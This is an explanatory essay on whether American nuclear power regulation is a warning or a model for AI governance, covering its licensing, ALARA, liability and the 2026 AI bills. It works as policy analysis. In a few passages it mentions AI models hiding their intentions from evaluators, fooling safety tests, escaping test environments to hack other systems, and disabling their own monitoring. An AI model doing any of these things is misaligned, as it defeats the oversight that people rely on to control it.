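# Nuclear power regulation as a warning or a model for AI policy

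## How nuclear power is regulated, and how it entered the AI debate

Governments regulate nuclear power through licences, inspections and safety rules that control who may build and run a reactor, and how. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this. People on opposite sides of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the NRC's record. Some want a government agency to license and inspect AI developers as the NRC licenses and inspects reactor operators. Others argue that the NRC made a safe technology too expensive to compete, and they expect an AI regulator to do the same. A third proposal is to create an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

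People in the debate often conflate the two agencies, which do different jobs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates nuclear safety in one country, the United States. It describes its work as issuing licences, conducting inspections, enforcing regulations and planning for incidents. It can refuse a company permission to build a plant and order a running plant to shut down.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In these checks, called safeguards, inspectors compare a country's records of uranium and plutonium with what they find on site. A serious discrepancy can go to the agency's governing board and then to the UN Security Council. Safeguards do not assess whether a reactor is well designed. The IAEA also publishes safety standards and sends review teams to governments that invite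 them, but it cannot license or close a reactor.

### From promoter to regulator

Congress set up the first American nuclear agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the AEC responsibility for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

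Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan, was an early test of AEC regulation. The AEC's own reactor safety committee raised concerns about the project. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recounts that the AEC withheld the committee's report from Michigan's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the licence application was still under review. The AEC went on to issue a "conditional" construction permit.

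During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the AEC was too lax on radiation standards, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental protection. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission chronology, a federal appeals court ruled in 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC's environmental reviews were too limited and that it had to analyse the impact of proposed plants on its own initiative. Six months later the AEC opened hearings on emergency core cooling, the systems that flood a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. These were among the longest rulemaking hearings in US history.

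By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on October 11, 1974, split the existing agency in two, and the successor agencies began operations on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy. The NRC, a five-member commission, kept only the regulation of civilian nuclear safety.

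The Act removed a conflict of interest but left open how strict the regulator should be. The legal standard was still "adequate protection" of the public, from the 1954 Act, and the agency had to judge what was adequate. That judgment shifted after March 1979, when about half the core melted in one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident caused no major release of dangerous radiation, but afterwards the NRC paid much more attention to operator training, emergency planning and how small equipment failures can grow into severe accidents.

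### What a reactor builder had to obtain

For most of this history, a company needed two separate approvals, the first of which was a construction permit. To get it, the company submitted an environmental report and a preliminary safety analysis of the design and the site. Agency staff reviewed both, the committee of outside reactor experts gave its opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the law requires that hearing before the agency may issue any construction permit.

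The second approval was an operating licence, which the company needed before it could load fuel. During construction, the company finished the detailed design and submitted a final safety analysis, while inspectors checked the work on site. Members of the public could ask for another hearing.

This order exposed builders to an unusual financial risk, because a company could spend heavily on construction and then fail to get permission to operate. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, says this concern led to a reform in 1989, when the NRC created the combined licence, which grants permission to build and (on conditions) to operate in one decision. The NRC also began to approve sites in advance and to certify standard designs that any builder could use. Of the reactors now running in the United States, only the two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up under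 a combined licence, because the reform came too late for the others.

### Four terms the argument depends on

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its radiation rules on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is free of risk. If a dose of 100 millisieverts raises a person's chance of cancer by one in a hundred, then under LNT a dose of 1 millisievert raises it by one in ten thousand. Studies of atomic-bomb survivors and other exposed groups fit a straight line down to around 100 millisieverts. Below that, any effect is too small to distinguish from the background rate of cancer, since about one American in five dies of a solid cancer anyway. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC says it adopted LNT in 1991 as a matter of policy,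 because it lacked convincing evidence that a safe threshold exists.

If every dose carries some risk, reducing doses that are already legal does some good. This is the reasoning behind ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", which requires operators to cut exposure below the legal limit as far as is reasonable. The limit for a worker is 50 millisieverts a year, but if a repair job would expose each worker to 10, the operator must still consider whether temporary shielding would lower that at a sensible cost.

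The regulation, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes in its guidance to licensees, defines ALARA as making "every reasonable effort" to keep exposures "as far below the dose limits in this part as is practical". The full definition, in the Commission's *ALARA* entry, requires operators to take into account the state of technology, the cost of improvements relative to their benefit to public health, and wider social considerations, but it sets no number at which operators may stop reducing exposures.

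People have read those words in two ways. In 2021, when it rejected petitions to abandon LNT and ALARA, the NRC explained that operators comply by taking reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, and need not reach an absolute minimum. Critics answer that people applied the rule more strictly in practice. Steven Biegalski, who chairs the nuclear engineering programme at Georgia Tech, told the Washington Examiner's *Is any amount of radiation safe?* that "reasonable" is subjective and can be taken to mean "as low as possible". The NRC has since moved towards the critics. In its 2026 proposal, it stands by its 2021 explanation of the rule but concedes that ALARA has often lacked a reasonable stopping point in practice, and that operators generally spend more to avoid a given dose than the agency's own valuation would justify. That concession concerns how people applied the rule, and the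 text itself could still be moderate. The NRC now proposes to delete ALARA while keeping the dose limits, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

A backfit is a new safety requirement that the regulator imposes on a plant it has already licensed, whether the plant is running or still under construction. A well-known example followed the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a worker started while using a lit candle to check for air leaks. The NRC later required existing plants to separate or shield the cables of their duplicate safety systems. Backfits matter to the cost argument because changing a finished or half-built structure usually costs more than changing a drawing. Since the 1980s the NRC has had to show that most backfits bring a substantial gain in safety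 that justifies their cost, though it can skip that test if it finds a measure necessary for adequate protection.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant will fail. Analysts list chains of events that could lead to failure and give each step a probability. If a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then all fail one time in a thousand, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in ten, that chain damages the reactor core about once in 100,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of many such chains to get a figure for the whole plant. Multiplying the probabilities is sound only if each one accounts for the earlier failures in the chain. The usual cautionary example is the fire at Browns Ferry, which disabled several safety systems that engineers had counted as backups for each other. The method also needs a fairly complete list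 of the ways a plant can fail.

### How the comparison reached AI policy

By the mid-2010s, researchers were drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history, mostly from nuclear weapons. The idea of licensing AI as governments license reactors reached a much larger audience on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows that the licensing agency and the IAEA came up in separate answers, and that a senator made the comparison with the NRC. Later accounts tend to combine these remarks.

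Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government might make companies pass tests and hold a licence for the "development and release" of sufficiently capable models. Taken literally, that would require permission twice, much as a reactor builder needed one approval to build and another to operate. When Senator John Kennedy later asked the witnesses which rules they would make, Altman proposed a new agency to license work on AI "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke a licence; safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape; and audits by independent experts. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he meant this for the far more powerful systems he expected, not for existing models.

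Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold would be by compute, the computing power used to train a model. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents, but conceded that this would be harder to define.

Altman cited the IAEA in an exchange with Senator Dick Durbin about how any American agency could deal with AI from other countries. Durbin had just set the nuclear examples aside because, he said, government had controlled that technology from the first day. "There is precedent," Altman said. "We've done it before with the IAEA." He thought international controls were workable because few companies make the necessary chips and the United States has power over those companies. He used the IAEA as evidence that countries can agree on common controls, but did not describe how it works. He also told Senator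 Lindsey Graham that the answer need not be a world organisation, as long as some set of controls had global effect.

Graham brought up the NRC, pointing out that you can't build a nuclear power plant without a licence and that a commission governs how you build it. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman replied, "Yeah. We've been calling for this."

Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, leaned towards the model of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before sale. He wanted developers to present a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Altman's position had changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation"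 that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier.

By then the comparison had a scholarly literature, which Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveys in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that pairs AI with nuclear terms, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She considered only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. After she dropped those that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendation for AI, 43 works remained.

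Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to the failed 1940s plans for international control of the atom. The second is international security and strategy. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is often used as a model, though most analyses also stress its limits. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where researchers study the NRC and the US aviation regulator for lessons on risk thresholds, audits, incident reporting and liability. Hatz calls this last area "a relatively new category" and "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. The seven works she discusses in it all date from 2024 or 2025.

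Some of that optimism probably comes from how she chose the works, since a search for writers who draw AI recommendations from nuclear history will mostly find writers who think that history has useful lessons. In her account of the domestic group, she also mentions no work on how licensing affected the price of reactors or the number built, which is where critics of the NRC begin.

Those critics see the nuclear record as a warning that a safety agency with the power to license will tighten its demands until a useful technology becomes too expensive to build. Advocates of licensing think the record proves that a government can make the developers of a dangerous technology show that it is safe before they use it, and they want AI companies to have to do the same.

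## The argument that nuclear regulation is a warning for AI

Jack Devanney (2020) makes the fullest version of the critics' case in *Why Nuclear Power has been a Flop*. He argues that nuclear power is inherently cheap and that American regulators, with the industry's help, made it expensive. Devanney trained as a naval architect and managed the construction of oil tankers in South Korea. His company, ThorCon, wants to build molten-salt reactors in Indonesia, so he has a commercial interest in how governments license new designs. Jason Crawford (2021), who writes about the history of technology, published a long summary of the book.

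### How Devanney explains the rise in cost

The argument starts from the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which holds that harm is proportional to dose, however small. Under LNT, 5,000 people who each receive 1 millisievert suffer the same total harm as one person who receives 5,000. Devanney compares this to saying that 5,000 people drinking a glass of wine each is the same as one person drinking 5,000 glasses. He argues that cells repair damage, so a dose spread over years does far less harm than the same dose received in an hour. His own model still assigns some risk to every dose, but much less than LNT does at low doses. He estimates that someone who received 4 millisieverts every month throughout a 70-year lifetime would lose about three days of life.

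Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, any reduction in radiation dose lowers risk, so the regulator always has a reason to ask for one. ALARA, the rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", gives it the authority to do so. Devanney reads "reasonably achievable" as whatever a plant can afford while still competing with coal or gas. On that reading, nuclear power can match the price of its rivals but never beat it, because the regulator can require any savings from a cheaper reactor design to be spent on lowering doses further.

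Nuclear costs had much more room to rise in the 1970s because fossil fuel prices jumped. The real price of coal in 1977 was two and a half times its 1970 level, and the price of oil rose faster. Utilities wanted reactors quickly and could absorb extra costs. Meanwhile, the AEC had begun to issue regulatory guides, publishing four in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 33 in 1972. The guides only advised staff on what they might ask for, but most builders complied because proposing an alternative meant a long negotiation. Once one applicant had accepted a guide, staff expected the same of the next. Devanney reports that a plant needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 and 1,267,000 in 1978, even though digital electronics should have reduced the amount.

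Fuel prices later fell. Coal companies closed their worst mines and pushed down their suppliers' prices, and by 2000 coal cost about what it had in 1970. Reactor builders could not cut their costs in the same way because the rules from the boom years stayed in force, a pattern Devanney calls the regulatory ratchet.

Devanney attributes the ratchet to the regulator's incentives. An official gets no credit for the electricity from a plant he approves, but may lose his job if the plant fails. The rational policy is therefore to approve as little as possible without driving away every applicant. Applicants also pay the NRC close to $300 for each hour of review, so a slow review brings in more money than a quick one. He says nearly everyone at the NRC is strongly pro-nuclear, but the incentives push them towards delay anyway.

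### His charges against the industry, and his remedies

Devanney blames the industry about as much as the regulator. Many utilities were regulated monopolies that could charge customers for construction costs plus a return, so they did little to resist new requirements. Vendors and officials told the public that a serious release of radiation would practically never happen, and then had to spend without limit trying to make that true. He says they also came to trust paperwork over physical tests. In Korea, he followed the principle "test the weld, not the welder" and had 24 inspectors check the ships themselves.

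He also accuses the national laboratories and their contractors of relying on exaggerated fear of radiation for their funding. Cleaning up Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, costs about $2.5 billion a year, although a 2003 survey found radiation along its riverbank mostly at or near natural background levels.

These charges complicate the lesson for AI. Devanney himself says that competition with cheap coal and oil kept the AEC's demands in check through the 1960s, and that the ratchet took hold only when builders stopped caring about cost. AI developers compete hard with one another and have strong reason to fight costly rules. If he is right about the 1960s, this competition should slow a ratchet in AI regulation, at least until a few firms become secure enough to welcome rules that keep others out.

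He would keep a regulator but replace ALARA with fixed dose limits that take into account the harm from the fuel people would otherwise burn. Officials could not press a plant to go below those limits. Developers would build full-size prototypes at a federal test site and subject them to the failures the designs are meant to withstand. An overseer could halt the tests at any time, and only a design that passed could go on to licensing. Operators would have to carry liability insurance. If the regulator missed a deadline set by legislators, the application would be approved automatically. A tax on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity would fund the agency, so it would gain a little from every plant that ran.

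Crawford found the arguments compelling but wrote that he did not yet know enough to evaluate them fully, and he asked for counterarguments. His post does not mention AI.

### Two steps that do not hold as stated

Devanney says that ALARA requires a plant to make any dose reduction it can afford, even if the cost outweighs the benefit. The rule's wording contradicts him, because it tells operators to weigh costs against health benefits and does not mention the price of coal. The NRC's 2026 concession about how people applied the rule gives him more support. But overspending on dose reduction is a much smaller problem than raising the cost of a whole plant to match its competitors.

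The dates also weaken his case against ALARA. He dates the turn in American construction costs to the very late 1960s, but the AEC didn't propose the rule until 1971, and the NRC, its successor, adopted it in 1975. He acknowledges in a footnote that ALARA in a sense codified what regulators were already doing. Some of his best examples also have little to do with routine doses. He complains that from 1972 designers had to plan for a large pipe breaking completely and instantly, which he considers physically impossible, but that requirement concerns accidents and could have existed without ALARA. These objections weaken his claim about ALARA more than his broader claim that nothing stopped officials from adding requirements.

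The claim about hourly fees is weaker. Congress decides each year how much the NRC may spend, and the law requires the agency to recover nearly all of that from the companies it regulates. Hourly fees bring in part of the money, and the NRC sets annual fees on licence holders to cover the rest. If longer reviews bring in more hourly fees, the annual fees fall and the agency has no more to spend.

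Devanney gives the annual fee for an operating plant as $4.6 million and dismisses it as far smaller than the income from a full application. But he is comparing one plant's fee with an entire review, and the annual fees from 94 reactors would come to about $430 million a year. A subtler version of his point may still be true, because a manager with a long queue of reviews has a better case for keeping staff when the next budget is set. His proposed tax on output has the same problem as his complaint. As long as Congress sets the agency's budget, the tax would change who pays without giving the agency a stake in how much power the plants produce.

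### Why he accepts accidents

Devanney thinks the official estimates of how often meltdowns will happen are worthless, because analysts cannot list every chain of events or find reliable probabilities for rare ones. For five serious faults, the NRC and the plant owners each calculated how much the fault had raised the risk of core damage. Their answers differed by more than a factor of ten in every case, and in one the NRC's figure was 800 times the owner's. Devanney doesn't claim that better rules would prevent meltdowns.

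He prefers to estimate the rate from past cases, counting six damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is one per 2,500, which he rounds to one per 3,000. At that rate, one of the 94 reactors in the United States would suffer core damage about every 32 years (3,000 divided by 94).

The accident rate depends on what one counts. Devanney counts cores, so the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan counts three times. Crawford counts three disasters (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Fukushima), which would give a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, or one every 53 years for the American fleet, though he repeats the figure of one per 3,000. Devanney says a stricter count could find as many as 12 damaged cores, which would mean one about every 13 years for the American fleet. These rates pool very different designs, including the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl,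 so they are only a rough guide to American plants. They are still far above the rate the AEC used to quote, one in a million reactor-years, which for 94 reactors would mean less than one accident every 10,000 years.

Devanney accepts such a rate because he thinks each accident does limited harm. By his count, Chernobyl killed about 50 people and may have shortened the lives of 1,500 more. He finds no measurable harm from radiation at Three Mile Island or Fukushima, and blames at least 1,600 deaths at Fukushima on a needless evacuation. A database of severe energy accidents from 1969 to 2000 lists about 81,000 deaths, 31 of them from nuclear accidents. One widely used estimate based on LNT puts the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl at about 8,000. Even assuming LNT, Devanney calculates that coal pollution causes the loss of roughly 400 times as much life as nuclear power for the same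 amount of electricity.

The argument depends entirely on that ceiling. If a meltdown could kill ten million people, one every 32 years would be intolerable, and a regulator that priced reactors out of the market would have helped the country. Anyone who applies Devanney's argument to AI therefore has to show that the worst AI accidents would also be limited. Most people who want AI developers licensed want it mainly because they doubt that.

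### How others carry the argument to AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, is the best-known person to make the comparison. He objects to the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe enough. In a July 2023 talk, he said that the principle had worked badly for the technology it was invented for and that applying it to AI would be "another catastrophic mistake", according to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*. The reporter took him to be talking about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons and has little to do with the cost of American reactors.

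Andreessen was more explicit that October in a manifesto for technological optimism, which claimed that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power. The manifesto does not go through the steps of Devanney's argument. Fortune (2023) noted that it mentions regulation only once, in a list of enemies that includes "regulatory capture". Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) agreed with Andreessen about the promise of nuclear energy but objected that many of the ideas he calls enemies help make technology useful.

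The Australian economist John Quiggin (2023) thought nuclear power was the wrong technology to pick. He wrote that new reactors have barely kept pace with closures, while the world now adds around 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as its entire nuclear capacity. The comparison overstates solar's contribution, because a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors. It also does little to explain why builders gave up on nuclear power in the 1970s, long before solar was cheap.

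Andreessen has since moved the blame to the agency itself. In remarks circulating in June 2026, he said that the Nixon administration planned a thousand reactors but also created the NRC, which set out to stop them, so the number built "rounds to zero". In fact, President Ford signed the law that created the NRC, after Nixon had resigned, and dozens of reactors have opened since. The country did fall hundreds short of a thousand, but that alone doesn't show that the regulator was the reason.

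Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made a more careful version of the argument in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI in a way that delays its spread by more than ten years and has no fixed end. Rules could be so strict that they amount to a ban. His example is American nuclear power, where building a plant is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990, in part, he says, because agencies can keep adding restrictions. Governments could also keep extending a short pause, as happened when Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 and eventually phased it out.

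Barnett expects this with AI because safety may be hard to prove. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law required developers to prove that a system was not doing so, he doubts that any could meet the standard for decades. He still thinks that many forms of regulation may be desirable.

By then Crawford had turned his reading of Devanney into a general theory. His May 2023 Roots of Progress essay, *Who regulates the regulators?*, describes a cycle in which a disaster leads to a review process, another disaster happens anyway, and everyone concludes that the review was too lax. He finds this pattern in the boards that approve medical research, in drug approval, in environmental review and at the NRC. He would rather make people liable for the harm they cause. When American employers became liable for injuries at work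 in the early 20th century, he writes, factories invested in safety and injury rates fell by around 90%. The essay mentions AI risk only in a line about liability.

He is more cautious about nuclear power than his theory might suggest. He calls the cause of the cost increases controversial, says that regulation is in his opinion the main one, and accepts that ALARA was not the only cause, since the US Navy and other countries also adopted it and some of them apply it more reasonably. His history also includes long periods when review worked. According to the account he relies on, the research boards ran well for almost 25 years, and after 1938 a new drug went on sale automatically if the Food and Drug Administration did not respond within 60 days. He also wonders why building codes and restaurant inspections seem to have avoided the same problem. So the tightening is at least not inevitable,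 and deadlines like those Devanney wants may help prevent it.

### Replies, and what the critics can say back

One reply accepts most of the history. In a 2023 review of a debate about pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander granted that the NRC had been far too cautious, and argued that regulation predictably errs by stopping good things along with bad ones. He suggested that this loss may be worth accepting if AI might destroy the world, but not if the worst AI can do is produce more spam.

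Alexander overstated both the NRC's safety record and its effect on construction. He wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since the NRC began work in 1975, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, so the claim holds only if "major" means deadly. He also wrote that the NRC had prevented any plant from being built between 1975 and 2023. Companies started almost no plants from scratch under the NRC, but plants they had begun earlier kept opening for years, including the second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee, which was begun in 1973 and finished in 2016.

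A defender of the warning can answer that extra caution improves safety only when the rules address the real danger. Devanney says that reactors built before 1970 have as good a safety record as later ones, and that regulators spent heavily on risks that were already negligible. An AI agency could likewise demand a lot of paperwork and still miss the dangerous system. Alexander raises a similar problem when he says that a strict regulator would be worse than a total stop if an AI could fool its tests. He puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of death or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50%. On those estimates a permanent halt looks riskier than continuing, and he favours only short, carefully designed pauses.

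Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, disputes that second number. He asks the reader to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no reactor started from then on would open in the United States until 2023. In 1973 the AEC had expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, so the listener might well have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Instead, the share settled at about 20% and other industries kept growing. Heninger agrees with the critics that the NRC kept tightening its rules until new plants were uneconomic, and he thinks this probably slowed growth. But he does not think it was a catastrophe, and he expects a country that held back AI to muddle through as well.

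Restricting nuclear power could do great harm without causing a catastrophe, and Devanney would say that it did, though the harm was hard to see. Americans burned coal and gas in place of uranium, and on his figures the pollution shortened many lives. But the country could use those fuels as a substitute for nuclear power. If AI could do things that nothing else can, such as speed up the search for cures, holding it back would do more harm than holding back reactors did. Barnett adds that a country that defied a ban on AI might become so rich that only something like a worldwide police state could sustain the ban. Heninger replies that few companies can make the most advanced chips, and that innovation seldom moves abroad when one country suppresses it. He concedes that researchers can work on AI remotely and that anyone can copy a finished system as software.

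Other sceptics ask how regulation would price AI out of the market. A reactor takes years to build, and its owner pays interest throughout, so new rules that force a design change halfway through can ruin the project. Developers train a model in months and can change it after release. The nuclear story would repeat literally only if officials kept changing the rules during training runs until AI cost more than the people whose work it does, and the field then lost its skilled engineers, which seems unlikely.

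The warning can still apply to AI even if the parallel with nuclear power is not exact. Barnett argues that the obstacle is a standard of proof no developer can meet, and such a standard would block a product just as effectively if it cost almost nothing to make. Delay could also do more harm in AI than in electricity, because a model approved two years late may be obsolete, while a reactor approved two years late can still run for decades. Regulation could also favour large companies. Devanney argues that established nuclear firms came to embrace the rules because the rules protected them from cheaper rivals, and a large AI company could afford a licence that a small one could not. These effects look more like those of drug approval than of reactor construction. Drug approval has made new medicines slower to arrive and more expensive, but it has not ended the industry.

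## The argument that nuclear regulation is a model for AI

Advocates of the nuclear model usually want to borrow particular tools of reactor regulation rather than copy the NRC entirely. Some of these tools would be much harder to apply to software than others.

### What AI would borrow from reactor regulation

The best-known tool of nuclear regulation is a licence before operation. The decisive moment for a reactor is when the operator loads the fuel, because until then an accident cannot release radiation from the core. AI has no moment as clear, since a company can use a new model internally for months before selling it, and some problems start during that period. Representative Sara Jacobs of California complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies'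 systems". A licence that applied only at release would come too late to prevent that. A licence to train a model, which Altman's 2023 testimony implied, would come before anyone knew what the model could do.

A licensing system also needs rules for changes made after a license is granted. The NRC lets operators modify a reactor without permission as long as the change adds no more than a minimal risk of an accident. AI developers update their models far more often than utilities rebuild plants, so an AI agency would need a similar rule, and someone would have to define "minimal."

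*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes that AI developers bear the burden of proof. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable risk, and a developer would have to show that its work stays below that level. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings and records of its training. The developer would also present evidence about its security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

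American reactor regulation is looser than this. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. Its staff also use a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. But the NRC uses these figures mainly to judge its own rules. Most plants now running got their licences by meeting specific engineering requirements. Their owners never had to prove that the total risk was below a set number, which is what Wasil and colleagues ask of AI developers.

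The safety case, which Marcus recommended at the 2023 hearing, is closer to British practice, in which the regulator looks for faults in the operator's argument. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* describes the general principle that operators must demonstrate that they will adequately control the risks over a plant's lifetime, and must take responsibility for those risks. An advantage for AI is that the regulator does not need to know in advance which tests matter. But the developer chooses the argument, so the regulator needs staff who can recognize a bad one.

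Since the late 1970s, the NRC has also stationed inspectors permanently at reactor sites, usually at least two per plant. They walk the site, read the logs and watch the control room. The AI equivalent would be a government evaluator with access to a company's unreleased models and internal records. Inspectors on site can still miss problems. While NRC inspectors were stationed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Workers found the damage in 2002.

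An earlier event at the same plant shows why reporting matters. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built it warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a core, but the warning did not reach other plants. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake at nearly full power. American operators must now tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many lesser events, then file a written report within 60 days. AI developers could likewise report incidents such as a model disabling its own monitoring, so that rivals could check their own systems for the same fault. Regulators could require such reports without estimating how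 likely a disaster is, but they would need a definition of an incident that companies cannot easily evade.

Cristian Trout (2024) proposes adapting nuclear power's liability rules for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site must carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance.

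Compulsory insurance matters because the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a company that would go bankrupt long before paying in full. Trout also expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and press for stricter rules. The weak point is the American limit of $16 billion. The Fukushima accident has cost Japan many times that, and Congress would have to decide who pays for damage above the limit. Insurers would also have to price cover for AI catastrophes with almost no past losses to go on, though the first nuclear insurers faced the same problem in 1957.

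### The three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that use some of these tools. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Condition for release | Who tests the model |
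|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The regulator must approve the model first | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, though the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |

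The MONITOR Act is the closest to a reactor licence. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act borrows more from the rest of the nuclear system. It would place evaluators inside companies and have models tested before internal use as well as release. It would also require incident reports and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

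The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research. The NRC has no comparable power. It can refuse to license a reactor, but it does not control how quickly reactor technology improves. Most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

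Trahan's bill shows how hard it is to define what a regulator should cover. The July version, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification. It adds higher tiers for developers that spend more on AI. A compute threshold is easy to check, but the size of a training run is only an indirect measure of danger. Reactor law relies less on such proxies, because a reactor's power and fuel are a good guide to how much radiation it could release.

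The sponsors do not appear to rely on the nuclear comparison. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not mention the NRC in their statements on the SAFE AI Act outline. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy wanted an outside check on the companies' work. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gave social media as the example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Maloy had earlier sponsored the ATOMIC Act, which, according to Deseret News (2026), would have national laboratories test the largest AI models for nuclear-related risks. That bill addresses the risk that AI might help people misuse nuclear technology, rather than whether to copy the NRC.

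All three bills are also at odds with the least disputed lesson of nuclear history, that the agency regulating a technology should not also promote it. They would put regulation in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The AEC combined the two roles in a similar way until 1974. A 2025 Senate bill would have kept advanced models off the market until they met safety criteria, and Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill gave this job to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional work. An independent commission like the NRC would avoid the problem, though it would take longer to set up.

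### Present harms and public trust

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical software, likes the nuclear model but objects to how AI companies have used it. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she writes that their comparison rests on the hypothetical risk that language models will soon lead to an artificial general intelligence that could wipe out humanity. She would apply nuclear-style safety engineering to the harm AI systems already do.

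Safety engineers start with a system's purpose, list the ways it could hurt someone when used for that purpose, and trace how small faults might combine. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes. One hazard is that the model leaves an allergy out of a summary. The engineer would set a limit on how often that may happen, add a check to catch it, and require evidence that the limit is met and the check works. Under this approach, a small model in a hospital could face stricter rules than a huge one that writes advertisements, whereas a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss the hospital model.

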